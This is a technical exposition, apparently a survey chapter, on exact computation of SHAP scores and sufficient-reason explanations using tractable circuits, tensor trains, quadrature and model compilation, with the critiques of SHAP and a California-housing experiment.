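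The value tensor contains v(S) for every input and coalition. A two-day version of the fever alarm has these entries:

| Known days | Weight for day 1 | Weight for day 2 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −½ | −½ | 0.18 |
| Day 1 | ½ | −½ | 0.4 |
| Day 2 | −½ | ½ | 0.4 |
| Both | ½ | ½ | 1 |

Multiplying either weight column by the values and adding the products gives a score of 0.41 for that day. Summing over shared indices in this way is called contraction.

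Both tensors have exponentially many entries, but we can store them as short chains. The coalition-weight train processes the features in order and tracks only which feature is being scored and how many others are in the coalition so far, so a rank of n² is enough. The value tensor combines the model's train and the data distribution's train with one small array per feature, which the paper calls a router. The router passes the model the observed value if the feature is in the coalition and the value drawn from the data distribution otherwise.

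Contracting the two trains one feature at a time gives a single train that holds the scores of every feature for every input. Its rank is n² times the product of the model's rank and the distribution's rank, where n is the number of features. With twenty features, a model of rank 10 and a distribution of rank 4, the rank is 16,000. If we compute the scores for only one feature at a time, the factor n² becomes n and the rank drops to 800.

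We can multiply a chain of matrices in any grouping, so we can do the work in parallel. With 1,024 features, we multiply neighbouring pairs to get 512 matrices, then 256, and reach the answer after ten rounds instead of 1,023 successive multiplications. Each multiplication also runs quickly in parallel. The total time is poly-logarithmic, growing with about the square of the logarithm of the problem size, provided the number of processors can grow polynomially.

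*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* gives a bound on the required number of processors that grows with n⁵ times the two ranks, where n is the number of features. For a hundred features, n⁵ is ten billion. Like the automaton paper, this one is theoretical and contains no timings.

Tensor trains can represent every hidden Markov model. They can also represent distributions such as Born machines, which come from quantum physics and obtain probabilities by squaring numbers that may be negative. The parallel result also covers trees, sums of trees, linear models and linear recurrent networks. For binarized neural networks, the paper proves the weaker result that computing the scores takes polynomial time if the network's width is fixed. Efficient computation depends on the arrays being connected in a chain. If they can be connected in any pattern, a small tensor network can represent any CNF formula,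 so computing interventional scores is #P-hard.

### Hidden Markov models and tensor trains as circuits

We can unroll a hidden Markov model into a probabilistic circuit. For each day and hidden state, a product unit multiplies the probability of that day's symptom by the output of a sum unit for the later days. The products are decomposable, because they separate each day from the later days, and the sums are smooth. The circuit is usually not deterministic, because many hidden histories can produce the same sequence of symptoms. A tensor train unrolls in the same way but may contain negative numbers.

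Two chains in the same order are compatible circuits, and the Kronecker product multiplies them much as the pairwise recursion for expected predictions does. Nothing in the method requires a chain, however. Let one circuit compute the data distribution and a compatible circuit compute the model with sums and products. Each pair of matching units then gets a list with one entry per coalition size, as in the algorithm of Arenas and colleagues:

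| Pair of units | Entry for coalition size k |
|---|---|
| Two input units for the same variable | For k = 0, the sum over all values of the data unit times the model unit. For k = 1, the model unit at the observed value times the total of the data unit |
| Two sums | The weighted sum of the entries for all pairs of their inputs |
| Two products | The convolution of the lists for their matching inputs |

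In the fever example, the input units for a flu day give the list [0.6, 1], which represents the factor 0.6 + z. For each feature, the running time is at most about n² times the product of the two circuit sizes. Determinism isn't needed once the model is written with sums and products, but converting a Boolean circuit to that form still requires it.

We can compute exact interventional scores for a decision tree under any smooth, decomposable distribution, so the features don't have to form a chain. We can score the leaves separately, and the condition for reaching a leaf is a product of tests on single variables, which we can regroup to match the distribution's circuit.

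### Replacing the coalition sum with an integral

*QuadraSHAP* (2026) computes Shapley values for product games, in which the value of a coalition is a product with one factor uⱼ for each member. It uses the identity

k! (n − k − 1)! / n! = ∫ tᵏ (1 − t)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵏ dt,

with t running from 0 to 1. The right-hand side has a simple meaning. Choose t at random, then let each of the other n − 1 players join independently with probability t. Any particular coalition of size k forms with exactly its Shapley weight. The score is therefore

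φᵢ = (uᵢ − 1) ∫ ∏ (1 − t + t uⱼ) dt,

where the product runs over all players except i.

Suppose three independent symptoms each occur with probability 0.4 and an alarm requires all three. The average prediction is 0.064, and each symptom known to be present multiplies it by 2.5. The integral of (1 + 1.5t)² from 0 to 1 is 3.25, so each symptom's score is 0.064 × 1.5 × 3.25 = 0.312. This is a third of 1 − 0.064, as expected, because the three symptoms are interchangeable.

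*QuadraSHAP* evaluates the integral with Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which takes a weighted average of the integrand at a few chosen points. With m points, the result is exact for polynomials of degree up to 2m − 1. For n players, the integrand is a polynomial of degree n − 1, so ⌈n/2⌉ points are enough. Fewer points give an approximation, and the paper shows how to choose their number for a required accuracy.

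The same integral improves the method of Van den Broeck and colleagues for independent features. In the conference example, their method computes four expected values of f₁ and then solves a system of equations. Quadrature needs only two expected values, about 0.617 at t = 0.211 and about 0.821 at t = 0.789. Their average is 23/32, and multiplying by ½ gives the score for following the guidelines, 23/64. Quadrature also avoids the rounding problems of Vandermonde systems. In the hidden Markov example, we could replace the polynomials with ordinary numbers and run the chain once for each quadrature point.

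*An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n²) Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) puts the fastest exact version of *QuadraSHAP* at about 2.5n² arithmetic operations for all n scores. The paper's own scheme takes about 1.5n² for large n, but it computes only one score exactly and estimates the others with guaranteed error bounds.

### Which scores are easy for which models

Marzouk and colleagues compare the three kinds of score across models and distributions. In this summary, "hard" means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP. Baseline scores use a reference input instead of a distribution, so their difficulty is the same in every column.

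| Model | Score | Independent features | Dataset | Hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, ensembles that add or average | Baseline | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| | Interventional | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| | Conditional | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Ensembles that take a majority vote | All three | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Neural networks with sigmoid units | All three | Hard | Hard | Hard |

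Marzouk and colleagues leave one combination open, conditional scores for sigmoid networks on a dataset, but the earlier theorem by Van den Broeck and colleagues implies that these scores are hard to compute. A sigmoid unit that reads a single yes/no feature has only two possible outputs, so its scores are a fixed multiple of the feature's own scores, which are hard to compute.

Changing the value function makes scores easier to compute only when the model is simple enough. For voting ensembles, computing the scores is hard even with a single reference input, when the value of any one coalition takes only one prediction to compute. To prove this, Marzouk and colleagues start from a CNF formula with m clauses and add a switch variable X. They build one tree per clause, which outputs 1 if the clause is true and X = 1, and add m − 1 trees that always output 0. A majority then requires all m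 clause trees to output 1, so the ensemble outputs 1 exactly when the formula is true and X = 1.

The input being explained sets every variable to 1, and the reference sets every variable to 0. Each coalition of the variables other than X defines one assignment, with its members set to 1 and the rest to 0. The score of X is positive if at least one assignment makes the formula true, and zero otherwise. For (A ∨ B) ∧ (¬A ∨ ¬B), the coalitions {A} and {B} make the formula true, each with weight 1/6, so the score of X is 1/3.

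If we average the same trees' outputs, we can score each tree separately. The two clause trees each give X a score of 2/3 and the remaining tree gives it zero, so the average is 4/9. We can't tell from this average whether any assignment makes both clauses true. For the contradictory formula A ∧ ¬A, the average score of X is still positive, while the score for the majority vote is zero.

Similarly, a boosted classifier's scores are easy to compute for the sum of its trees' outputs but hard for the class it finally selects.

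For sigmoid networks, the proof uses weighted voting. Suppose three shareholders have 5, 5 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 10. The third shareholder is powerless because their vote can never change the result. Deciding whether a voter is powerless is co-NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method would imply P = NP. A very steep sigmoid unit with the votes as weights reproduces the result of each ballot almost exactly. With all ones as the input and all zeros as the reference, a voter's baseline score is almost zero if the voter is powerless and noticeably larger otherwise.

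### Which score is right

Interventional scores are often easier to compute than conditional scores, but they measure something different, and researchers disagree about which of the two an explanation should report. In the earlier example, two features are exact copies of one fair coin, the model is f = x₁, and the input is (1, 1).

| Known features | Conditional value | Interventional value |
|---|---|---|
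| None | ½ | ½ |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 1 | ½ |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Scores of X₁ and X₂ | ¼ and ¼ | ½ and 0 |

The rules give different results only when X₂ alone is known. Under the conditional rule, X₁ must also be 1. The interventional rule samples X₁ from its marginal distribution, so half the time it evaluates the model on (0, 1), an input that never occurs.

Critics of conditional scores object that X₂ gets credit although the model never uses it. An auditor could not tell from a conditional score, for example, whether a lending model uses an applicant's sex. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum proposed interventional scores in 2020, and Marzouk and colleagues say that researchers introduced the alternatives to conditional scores mainly to fix such problems. Conditional scores also depend on which irrelevant columns are in the table. If we add eight more copies of the coin, the conditional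 score of X₁ falls from ¼ to 1/20 and its interventional score remains ½, although the model and its predictions are the same.

Defenders reply that X₂ is informative, because anyone who knows X₂ can predict the output with certainty. Giving it credit doesn't violate the dummy axiom, since the axiom applies to the value function and X₂ changes the conditional value. This can be an advantage when, for example, a lender removes sex from the inputs but keeps a close proxy for it. The interventional score for sex is then zero, while a conditional score can reveal that the predictions still depend statistically on sex. But a conditional score cannot distinguish this case from one in which the model uses sex directly.

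The main objection to interventional scores is that they depend on how the model behaves on impossible inputs. Frye and colleagues argued in 2020 for keeping explanations on the "data manifold", the region where real inputs lie. For example, the model g = x₁ + 10x₁(1 − x₂) agrees with f on (0, 0) and (1, 1), the only inputs that occur, so no test on real data could distinguish the two. But g returns 11 on (1, 0), and as a result its interventional scores at (1, 1) are 3 and −2.5. These scores are a strange explanation for a prediction of 1 from a model that only outputs 0 or 1 on real inputs. Training also provides no evidence about the correct output on (1, 0), so the model's output there may be an accident of the learning algorithm.

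The reply is that g does respond to x₂, which could matter. If the features are readings from two sensors that normally agree and the second sensor fails, f would ignore the fault, but g could return 11. Conditional scores are ¼ and ¼ for both models, so they would not reveal this difference. The argument is strongest when unusual combinations of feature values could arise through faults, fraud or a change in the population. It is weak for combinations that are impossible by definition, such as a pregnancy longer than the patient's life.

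Interventional scores are therefore better for finding which inputs a program uses, and conditional scores for finding which facts about a case make its prediction likely. Neither generally predicts the effect of changing something in the world. If an applicant's income also affects their savings, a raise would change both, but the interventional rule replaces the income and draws the savings without regard to the new value. Predicting the effect of the raise requires a causal model of how the features influence each other, which a circuit for their joint distribution does not provide by itself.

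## Sufficient reasons and most probable states as explanations

SHAP scores divide a number among the features. Other explanations consist of a set of features that is enough to determine the decision, or a complete input to compare with the one being explained. Circuits can find the sets by counting and the inputs by maximising probability.

### Maximising instead of summing

Replacing the sums in a deterministic circuit with maxima finds its most probable state. This works because determinism gives each possible state exactly one walk down the circuit, and taking maxima selects the most probable walk.

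Without determinism, several walks can lead to the same state, and the pass counts only the largest of them. Take a variable with values *a*, *b* and *c*, and an even mixture of two components. The first component assigns probability 0.6 to *a* and 0.4 to *c*, and the second assigns 0.6 to *b* and 0.4 to *c*. The most probable value is *c*, with probability 0.4, but the pass scores it at 0.2 and returns *a* or *b*, which each score 0.3.

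| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First component, times ½ | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Second component, times ½ | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The most probable value is c, at 0.4. The pass never adds the two entries for c, so it returns a or b, at 0.3. The error grows quickly in larger circuits. If a circuit multiplies fifty independent copies of this mixture, the pass returns a state about 1.8 million times less probable than the most probable one.

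Darwiche notes that Poon and Domingos used the pass on sum-product networks without realising that it needs determinism. Later papers noticed the mistake.

The pass is still useful as an approximation. *Explaining Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models* (Karanam, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) uses it to turn a sum-product network into a tree of readable rules. The algorithm runs the pass on each training record to assign it to one branch of every sum. It then trains a second model, such as a decision tree, to predict the branch from the observed features, and labels the branch with the features that matter most. In a small example with the variables Write, Study and Pass, the tree shows that all three are independent when Write is false, but Study and Pass depend on each other when it is true. The labels are approximate and describe the whole distribution rather than a single prediction.

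### Completing everything or only a part

The mixture above becomes deterministic if we add a variable H that records which component produced the value. The pass then correctly gives 0.3 as the probability of the most probable pair, such as H = 1 with value a. But the original question was about the value alone, with H summed out. Adding a variable for each sum makes any smooth, decomposable circuit deterministic in the same way. Finding the most probable state of the original circuit, which is NP-hard without determinism, is then the same as maximising over the original variables while summing out the added ones. Maximising over some variables while summing out others is therefore NP-hard even on deterministic circuits.

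Mixing the two rules in one pass does not generally work, because the order of the operations matters. In this circuit the choice of component comes first, so a single pass maximises over values inside each component and then adds the results. This gives 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, which is not the probability of any value. The correct order is to add first and then maximise, which gives max(0.3, 0.3, 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.4.

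Darwiche describes circuits that enforce this order. Each or-gate decides the value of one variable, and decisions about maximised variables never lie below decisions about summed-out ones. One pass, maximising at the upper gates and adding at the lower ones, gives the exact answer in time linear in the circuit's size. But rearranging a circuit into this form can make it exponentially larger.

### The likeliest input with the opposite decision

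The simplest explanation of this kind is the most likely completion of a partly known input, such as "probably a smoker" for the insurer's coughing customer. It shows a typical case behind a prediction, but the expected prediction also averages over less likely ones.

A more informative query asks for the most probable input that receives the opposite decision. In the conference example, the classifier accepts a paper that follows the guidelines (G) and has either a deep result (D) or both a new framework (W) and nice applications (A). The paper being explained has everything except a deep result. Rejected papers satisfy

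¬G ∨ (G ∧ ¬D ∧ (¬W ∨ (W ∧ ¬A))).

Suppose the features G, D, W and A are independent and occur in 90%, 20%, 30% and 40% of papers, respectively. Where a branch leaves a variable free, the pass uses the larger of its two probabilities. A missing framework therefore gives 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, while a framework without applications gives 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The pass multiplies the larger value, 0.42, by 0.8 for the missing deep result and 0.9 for following the guidelines, which gives 0.302. A rejected paper that ignores the guidelines has a probability of at most 0.034. The most probable rejected paper therefore follows the guidelines and has none of the other features.

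That paper differs from ours in two features. To find a closer one, we can halve the weight of every value that differs from ours. The paper with neither framework nor applications then scores 0.302/4 = 0.076, and one that lacks only the framework scores 0.202/2 = 0.101, so the answer becomes our paper without its new framework. Features that nobody can change, such as an applicant's age, can stay fixed.

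If each unchanged value has weight 1 and each changed value has weight ½, the pass ignores the distribution and finds the fewest changes that reverse the decision. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, call the changed features a contrastive reason, which is a set of features that can alter the prediction when changed. They report that finding the smallest contrastive reason takes polynomial time for decision trees but is NP-hard for neural networks.

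The rejection circuit must be decomposable, but it needn't be deterministic. If two of its branches cover the same paper, both give it the same weight, so the overlap doesn't change the maximum. When features are dependent and a second circuit supplies their probabilities, that second circuit must be deterministic and compatible with the circuit for the opposite decision. For decision trees and diagrams, swapping the "true" and "false" end points gives the opposite decision, but this does not work for every d-DNNF circuit.

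### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is a set of features whose observed values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. The full set of features is always sufficient, so only minimal sets are interesting. A sufficient reason is subset-minimal if none of its proper subsets is sufficient, though it may still be larger than some other sufficient reason.

To test whether a set of features is sufficient, we fix those features, count the accepted completions in one sweep of the d-DNNF circuit, and compare that count with the total number of completions. For our paper, fixing G, W and A leaves two completions, and the classifier accepts both. If we also release either W or A, it accepts only three of the four completions, and if we release G instead, it accepts only half. The only minimal sufficient reason is therefore {G, W, A}.

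The same procedure finds one subset-minimal reason for any input. It starts with all features and tries to remove each in turn, keeping those whose removal breaks the guarantee. One attempt per feature is enough, because a feature that is needed now will still be needed when fewer others are fixed. With n features, this takes n sweeps. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is much harder. Bassan and colleagues cite a 2020 proof that it is NP-hard even for decision trees.

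Shih, Choi and Darwiche introduced minimal explanations of this type in 2018, for Bayesian network classifiers compiled into decision diagrams. In 2020, Darwiche and Hirth called them sufficient reasons and defined the complete reason for a decision as the disjunction of all of them. For a paper with all four features, the sufficient reasons are {G, D} and {G, W, A}, so the complete reason is G ∧ (D ∨ (W ∧ A)). The paper would still be accepted without the deep result, because it also has the framework and the applications. The number of sufficient reasons can grow exponentially, so a circuit for the complete reason can be far smaller than a list of them.

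Sufficient and contrastive reasons determine each other. Every sufficient reason must share a feature with every contrastive reason, since otherwise someone could reverse the decision without changing the features that guarantee it. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses the exact version of this rule, which is that the minimal sufficient reasons are the minimal sets that share a feature with every minimal contrastive reason. For the paper with all four features, the minimal contrastive reasons are {G}, {D, W} and {D, A}. The minimal sets that share a feature with all three are again {G, D} and {G, W, A}.

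### Reasons that hold with high probability

A sufficient reason must guarantee the decision for every possible completion of the remaining features, however unlikely, so it can include nearly every feature. In 2021, Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck proposed probabilistic sufficient explanations, small sets of features that make the same decision very likely under the data distribution. Their algorithm searches for these sets using probabilistic circuits and expected predictions.

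Bassan and colleagues define a local δ-sufficient reason as a set S with

Pr( f(Z) = f(x) | Z_S = x_S ) ≥ δ,

where Z is an input drawn from the data distribution. For a yes/no classifier that accepts x, the left-hand side is the expected prediction given the features in S. If each feature of a paper is 1 with probability ½, the values are as follows:

| Known about our paper | Probability of acceptance |
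|---|---|
| Nothing | 5/16 |
| Guidelines | 5/8 |
| Guidelines, no deep result | 1/4 |
| Guidelines and framework | 3/4 |
| Guidelines and applications | 3/4 |
| Guidelines, framework and applications | 1 |

For δ = 0.6, the guidelines alone are enough. For δ = 0.7, the two minimal reasons are the guidelines with the framework and the guidelines with the applications.

The third row shows why the search is difficult. Learning that there is no deep result lowers the probability from 5/8 to 1/4, so a larger set can give a weaker guarantee, and removing features one at a time may stop too early. Suppose a monitor reports whether two independent sensors agree. Each is on with probability 0.2, and both are on now. With δ = 0.6, we cannot remove either sensor alone, because knowing only that one is on leaves a 0.2 probability of agreement. But if we remove both, the probability is 0.2² + 0.8² =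 0.68, so the empty set qualifies.

Bassan and colleagues cite a 2022 proof that finding a subset-minimal local δ-sufficient reason is NP-hard even for decision trees with uniformly distributed inputs. The difficulty is in choosing the set of features, since the probability that fixing a given set preserves the tree's prediction is easy to compute.

They show that the problem is easier for global reasons, which average the probability over all inputs x. In the sensor example, the average is 0.565 when no sensor is known, 0.68 when one is known and 1 when both are. This average never falls as the set grows. To see why, consider all inputs that agree on the known features, and let q_c be the share in class c. Two random members of this group are in the same class with probability Σ q_c². Learning another feature splits the group into smaller ones whose class shares average to q_c, and the average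 of the squares is at least the square of the average. Removing features one at a time therefore always ends at a subset-minimal set.

For a decision tree with independent features, the average is also easy to compute. It is the probability that two inputs with the same values on S and independent values elsewhere reach leaves with the same label. This probability is a sum over pairs of leaves with the same label, and each term is a product with one factor per feature. If the distribution is given by a dataset, Bassan and colleagues obtain polynomial-time results for any model whose predictions take polynomial time, including neural networks. Local reasons remain NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles even in that case.

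Solving the global problem does not reliably solve the local one. With δ = 0.6, a single sensor is a global reason, but for our input, with both sensors on, fixing that sensor gives only a 0.2 probability of the same report. Using a dataset's empirical distribution can also produce uninformative reasons. If a customer's exact income appears in only one record, knowing the income determines the prediction, so {income} is a sufficient reason for the prediction, whatever the model.

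These results are theoretical. Yang (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Probabilistic Global and Local Sufficient Explanation*, presents a two-page plan to test them on decision trees and circuits, and credits the complexity results to Huang and his collaborators. The plan lists decision trees, forests, and compatible pairs of classifier and distribution as tractable. This cannot hold in general for forests that decide by majority vote, because their average decision is #P-hard to compute even when features are independent. Global reasons also need more than compatibility when features are dependent, because their average divides by the probability of each setting of the known features, much like the conditional SHAP scores that are hard to compute.

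### Credit for features outside every sufficient reason

The missing deep result is not part of any minimal sufficient reason for accepting our paper, yet the circuit algorithm gave it a SHAP score of −9/64. Huang and Marques-Silva call such a feature irrelevant to the prediction. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they argued that even exact scores can misstate how important features are, so better computation would not solve the problem. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they proved that for any number of features from four up, there is a yes/no classifier and an input for which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score.

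Létoffé and colleagues give an even simpler example, a regression model whose two features are fair coin flips. The input being explained is (1, 1).

| X₁ | X₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −½ |
| 0 | 1 | 1½ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The output is always 1 when X₁ = 1, so {X₁} is the only minimal sufficient reason. But the average output is ¾, and it rises to 1¼ when only X₂ = 1 is known. Learning X₁ = 1 therefore raises the expected output by ¼ if X₁ comes first and lowers it by ¼ if X₁ comes second, so the score of X₁ is 0. X₂ gets the whole ¼ difference between the output and the average. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) describe a family of such models in which the score of X₂ can be any non-zero number while that of X₁ stays at 0.

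*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé et al., 2024) acknowledges two possible objections to the early examples, that they were rare and that they treated classes as numbers. It answers them with regression models on real-valued features, including one that is Lipschitz-continuous, meaning its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input.

A more basic reply is that relevance and SHAP scores measure different things. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva respond that they cannot see any meaning for the scores that would not mislead people. They also point out that earlier advocates of Shapley values promised a score of 0 for any feature with no influence on the prediction.

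In the conference example, the score of −9/64 is meaningful because a missing deep result is evidence against acceptance until the framework and the applications are both known. For any classifier that, like this one, only rewards features, a feature absent from an accepted input is always logically irrelevant, but its score is negative unless the classifier never uses it. A reader can correctly take a negative score to mean that the feature counted against the decision but was outweighed. A feature that the classifier never uses gets a score of zero, as the dummy axiom requires.

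The regression example is harder to defend. X₁ scores 0 because two opposite effects cancel, so someone who reads the score as "X₁ did not matter" will be wrong about the one feature that guarantees the output. The criticism is valid against the common practice of reading scores as a ranking of what mattered, even though the scores are correct averages of the gains in their definition.

Létoffé and colleagues quote another defence of SHAP from recent work, based on the method's successful applications and the more than 34,000 citations its original paper had received by May 2025. They reply that popularity cannot establish rigour. Successful applications show that the scores can be useful, but not that they are reliable for any particular prediction.

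### Repaired scores

Marques-Silva and colleagues locate the fault in the value function rather than in the Shapley value. They replace the expected prediction with a test of sufficiency:

v(S) = 1 if S is a sufficient reason, and 0 otherwise.

S need not be minimal here. A feature's Shapley value in this game is 0 exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The scores add up to 1 and also make sense for classes with no numerical order. For regression, the user has to choose how much the output must change to count as different.

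In our paper's game, a coalition wins only if it contains G, W and A, so each of these gets 1/3 and the missing deep result gets 0. In the regression example, X₁ gets 1 and X₂ gets 0.

The repaired scores lose some information, because a coalition that makes the decision 99.9% certain has the same value as one that gives no information about it. If nearly every submitted paper has nice applications, the ordinary score for having them is close to 0, because knowing this adds little information, but the repaired score is still 1/3. Which score is better depends on whether the user wants to know what guarantees the decision or what distinguishes this paper from others.

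Testing sufficiency also leaves open how to share the credit. Voting theory offers several rules besides the Shapley value. The Deegan–Packel index treats all minimal winning coalitions as equally likely and divides each one's credit equally among its members. The Holler–Packel index counts how many minimal winning coalitions contain each player. For the paper with all four features, they give different results:

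| Feature | Shapley | Deegan–Packel | Holler–Packel, scaled to add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | 7/12 | 5/12 | 2/5 |
| Deep result | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| New framework | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/5 |
| Nice applications | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/5 |

The Shapley value ranks the deep result above the framework because it completes a winning coalition more often. The Holler–Packel index ranks them equally because each belongs to one minimal reason. Marques-Silva and colleagues say that such alternatives to the Shapley value can also be unsatisfactory. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) describes the choice of index as understudied and compares the formal principles that different indices satisfy. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper on database queries, also discusses the criticism of SHAP and suggests other measures derived from the Shapley value.

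Létoffé and colleagues report that nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for the repaired scores. Their program nuSHAP estimates the scores by sampling feature orderings. For complex models, it checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs, so a set of features may pass because the sample contains no counterexample.

Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with the standard SHAP software on ten tabular datasets and the MNIST images, measuring how well the two methods' top five features agreed on a scale from 0 to 1. The average agreement ranged from 0 on MNIST to 0.84 on the iris dataset. They conclude that the two rankings are essentially uncorrelated, which fits most of the datasets but not iris. The experiment shows that the choice of value function matters in practice, but it cannot show which ranking is better because it has no independent measure of importance.

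Circuits do allow an exact calculation when the classifier is monotone, meaning that changing a feature from 0 to 1 never turns acceptance into rejection. We can then test whether a coalition guarantees acceptance by setting every absent feature to 0, the worst possible value. The repaired score of an accepted input is therefore its baseline score with an all-zeros reference, which the gate-by-gate algorithm computes exactly on a deterministic, decomposable circuit. For a rejected input, the reference is all ones and the scores change sign. If the classifier is not monotone, the worst values can differ between coalitions, so no single reference input works for all of them.

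## Compiling a trained model exactly and how large the circuit grows

The algorithms for exact SHAP scores take a circuit as input, but most trained models are not circuits. Compilation translates a model into a circuit that gives the same output on every input. Every yes/no function of yes/no features has a d-DNNF circuit, because we can list the accepted inputs and join them with an or-gate. But with fifty features, the list could contain about a quadrillion inputs. Compilation is useful only if a much smaller circuit exists and a program can find it.

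The or-gate translation described earlier turns a decision tree into a d-DNNF in linear time. Numerical features need one extra step, because a tree may test on the same path whether income exceeds 30,000 and whether it exceeds 50,000. Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, use the standard solution of cutting such a feature into intervals and treating it as categorical. The two thresholds here give three intervals, and the translation is exact because the tree treats all incomes within an interval the same way.

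### One neuron, step by step

Consider a neuron that outputs 1 if at least two of its three inputs are 1. The obvious formula is

(x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₁ ∧ x₃) ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₃).

It is correct but not deterministic, because the input (1, 1, 1) makes all three terms true. Adding the counts for each term would give 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 accepted inputs instead of 4.

Bertossi and León (2023), in *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers*, build the formula from a table with a row for each input and a column for each threshold:

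| Inputs read so far | At least one is 1 | At least two are 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | x₁ | false |
| x₁, x₂ | x₂ ∨ x₁ | x₂ ∧ x₁ |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | x₃ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₁ | (x₃ ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₁)) ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₁) |

Each entry uses only entries from the row above, and the bottom right entry is the neuron. An input with weight −1 enters the table negated. The next step rewrites the formula as a CNF,

(x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₃) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃),

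which requires that no two inputs are both 0.

A top-down compiler now splits on one variable at a time. Setting x₁ to 1 satisfies the first two clauses and leaves x₂ ∨ x₃. Setting x₁ to 0 leaves x₂ ∧ x₃. Splitting x₂ ∨ x₃ on x₂ gives the final circuit:

(x₁ ∧ (x₂ ∨ (¬x₂ ∧ x₃))) ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃)

This is a d-DNNF. After smoothing, one sweep counts three accepted inputs in the left branch and one in the right, for the correct total of four. If the inputs are fair coins, the scoring algorithm gives the three variables scores of 1/3, 1/3 and −1/6 for the input (1, 1, 0).

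On larger formulas, top-down compilers also separate parts that share no variables and reuse results for parts they have already compiled. *A Distributed Framework for Compiling and Reasoning with d-DNNF* (2026) lists C2D, Dsharp, d4 and SharpSAT-TD as the state of the art. These compilers typically produce decision-DNNF circuits, in which every or-gate branches on the two values of one variable.

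Bottom-up compilers start with small circuits and combine them with "and" and "or", often producing ordered decision diagrams. For our neuron, such a diagram tests the inputs in order and tracks only how many were 1. It needs one node for x₁, two for x₂ (one for each value of x₁) and one for x₃, because x₃ matters only if exactly one earlier input was 1. That makes four nodes, compared with seven in a full tree of tests. *BDD4BNN*, a 2021 framework, and *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) also use decision diagrams to analyse binarized networks.

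### Bayesian network classifiers and random forests

Adding a third symptom with the same probabilities as the other two to the earlier flu model leads to the same circuit. Each symptom present still multiplies the odds of flu by 3, and each one absent halves them. With one symptom the odds are 3 × ½ × ½ = 0.75, and with two they are 3 × 3 × ½ = 4.5. A classifier that chooses the more probable class therefore predicts flu exactly when at least two of the three symptoms are present.

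Naive Bayes classifiers, logistic regressions that output a label, and neurons with a step activation all compare a weighted sum with a threshold, so the same algorithm can compile all three into decision diagrams. Chan and Darwiche published it in 2003 for naive Bayes classifiers. It merges two partial inputs if completing both in the same way always gives them the same label.

*Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Zhang and Darwiche, 2026) handles general networks and any number of classes. Its algorithm reads the features in groups and stops when the remaining features cannot change the decision. Suppose the unread symptoms depend on the disease only through a hidden variable, such as whether the lungs are inflamed. The algorithm compares the joint probability of flu and the known symptoms with that of every other disease, once with inflammation and once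 without. If flu is ahead in both cases, no unread symptom can change the decision, because it can only change how much weight each case gets relative to the other. Zhang and Darwiche report significantly faster compilation than the previous best method. Their output has a property suited to finding sufficient reasons, while SHAP scores require a d-DNNF. A compiled classifier represents only the chosen class, so its scores explain the decision and not the probability behind it.

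For random forests, Ji and Darwiche sort the trees' votes with a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of comparators that each take two values and put the larger one first. For votes of 0 or 1, the larger value is their "or" and the smaller is their "and". Sorting three votes puts the 1s first, so the second output is 1 if at least two trees voted yes. The formula for this output is (v₃ ∧ (v₁ ∨ v₂)) ∨ (v₁ ∧ v₂), the same as the neuron's. Replacing each vote with its tree's circuit gives a circuit for the forest.

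This circuit is compact but usually not decomposable, because different trees test the same features. Ji and Darwiche convert it into a decision graph that yields sufficient reasons, which they acknowledge takes more computation than methods that only query a logic solver. Converting it into a d-DNNF to compute SHAP scores cannot always be quick, because computing exact scores for a majority vote is #P-hard.

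Solver-based methods keep their formulas short by adding an auxiliary variable for each vote. Bertossi and León avoid auxiliary variables because the scoring algorithm cannot use a circuit that contains them, and removing them afterwards can destroy determinism. For example, (a ∧ x) ∨ (¬a ∧ y) is deterministic because a cannot be both 1 and 0, but removing a leaves x ∨ y, where x and y can both be true at once.

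### A network for California house prices

Bertossi and León tested the whole procedure on 20,640 groups of houses from the 1990 California census. The network uses 13 yes/no inputs to predict whether a group's median house value is above average. Eight inputs indicate whether a numerical feature, such as income or population, is above average, and the other five describe the location relative to the ocean. The network has one hidden layer of 13 neurons and one output neuron, and all its weights are 1 or −1.

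| Stage | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Network to CNF formula | 2,391 clauses | 1.3 hours |
| Formula to d-DNNF, through a decision diagram | 18,671 nodes | 0.83 seconds |
| All SHAP scores for 100 inputs, using the circuit | 1,300 scores | 4.2 minutes |
| All SHAP scores for 100 inputs, using the network as a black box | The same 1,300 scores | 7.7 hours |

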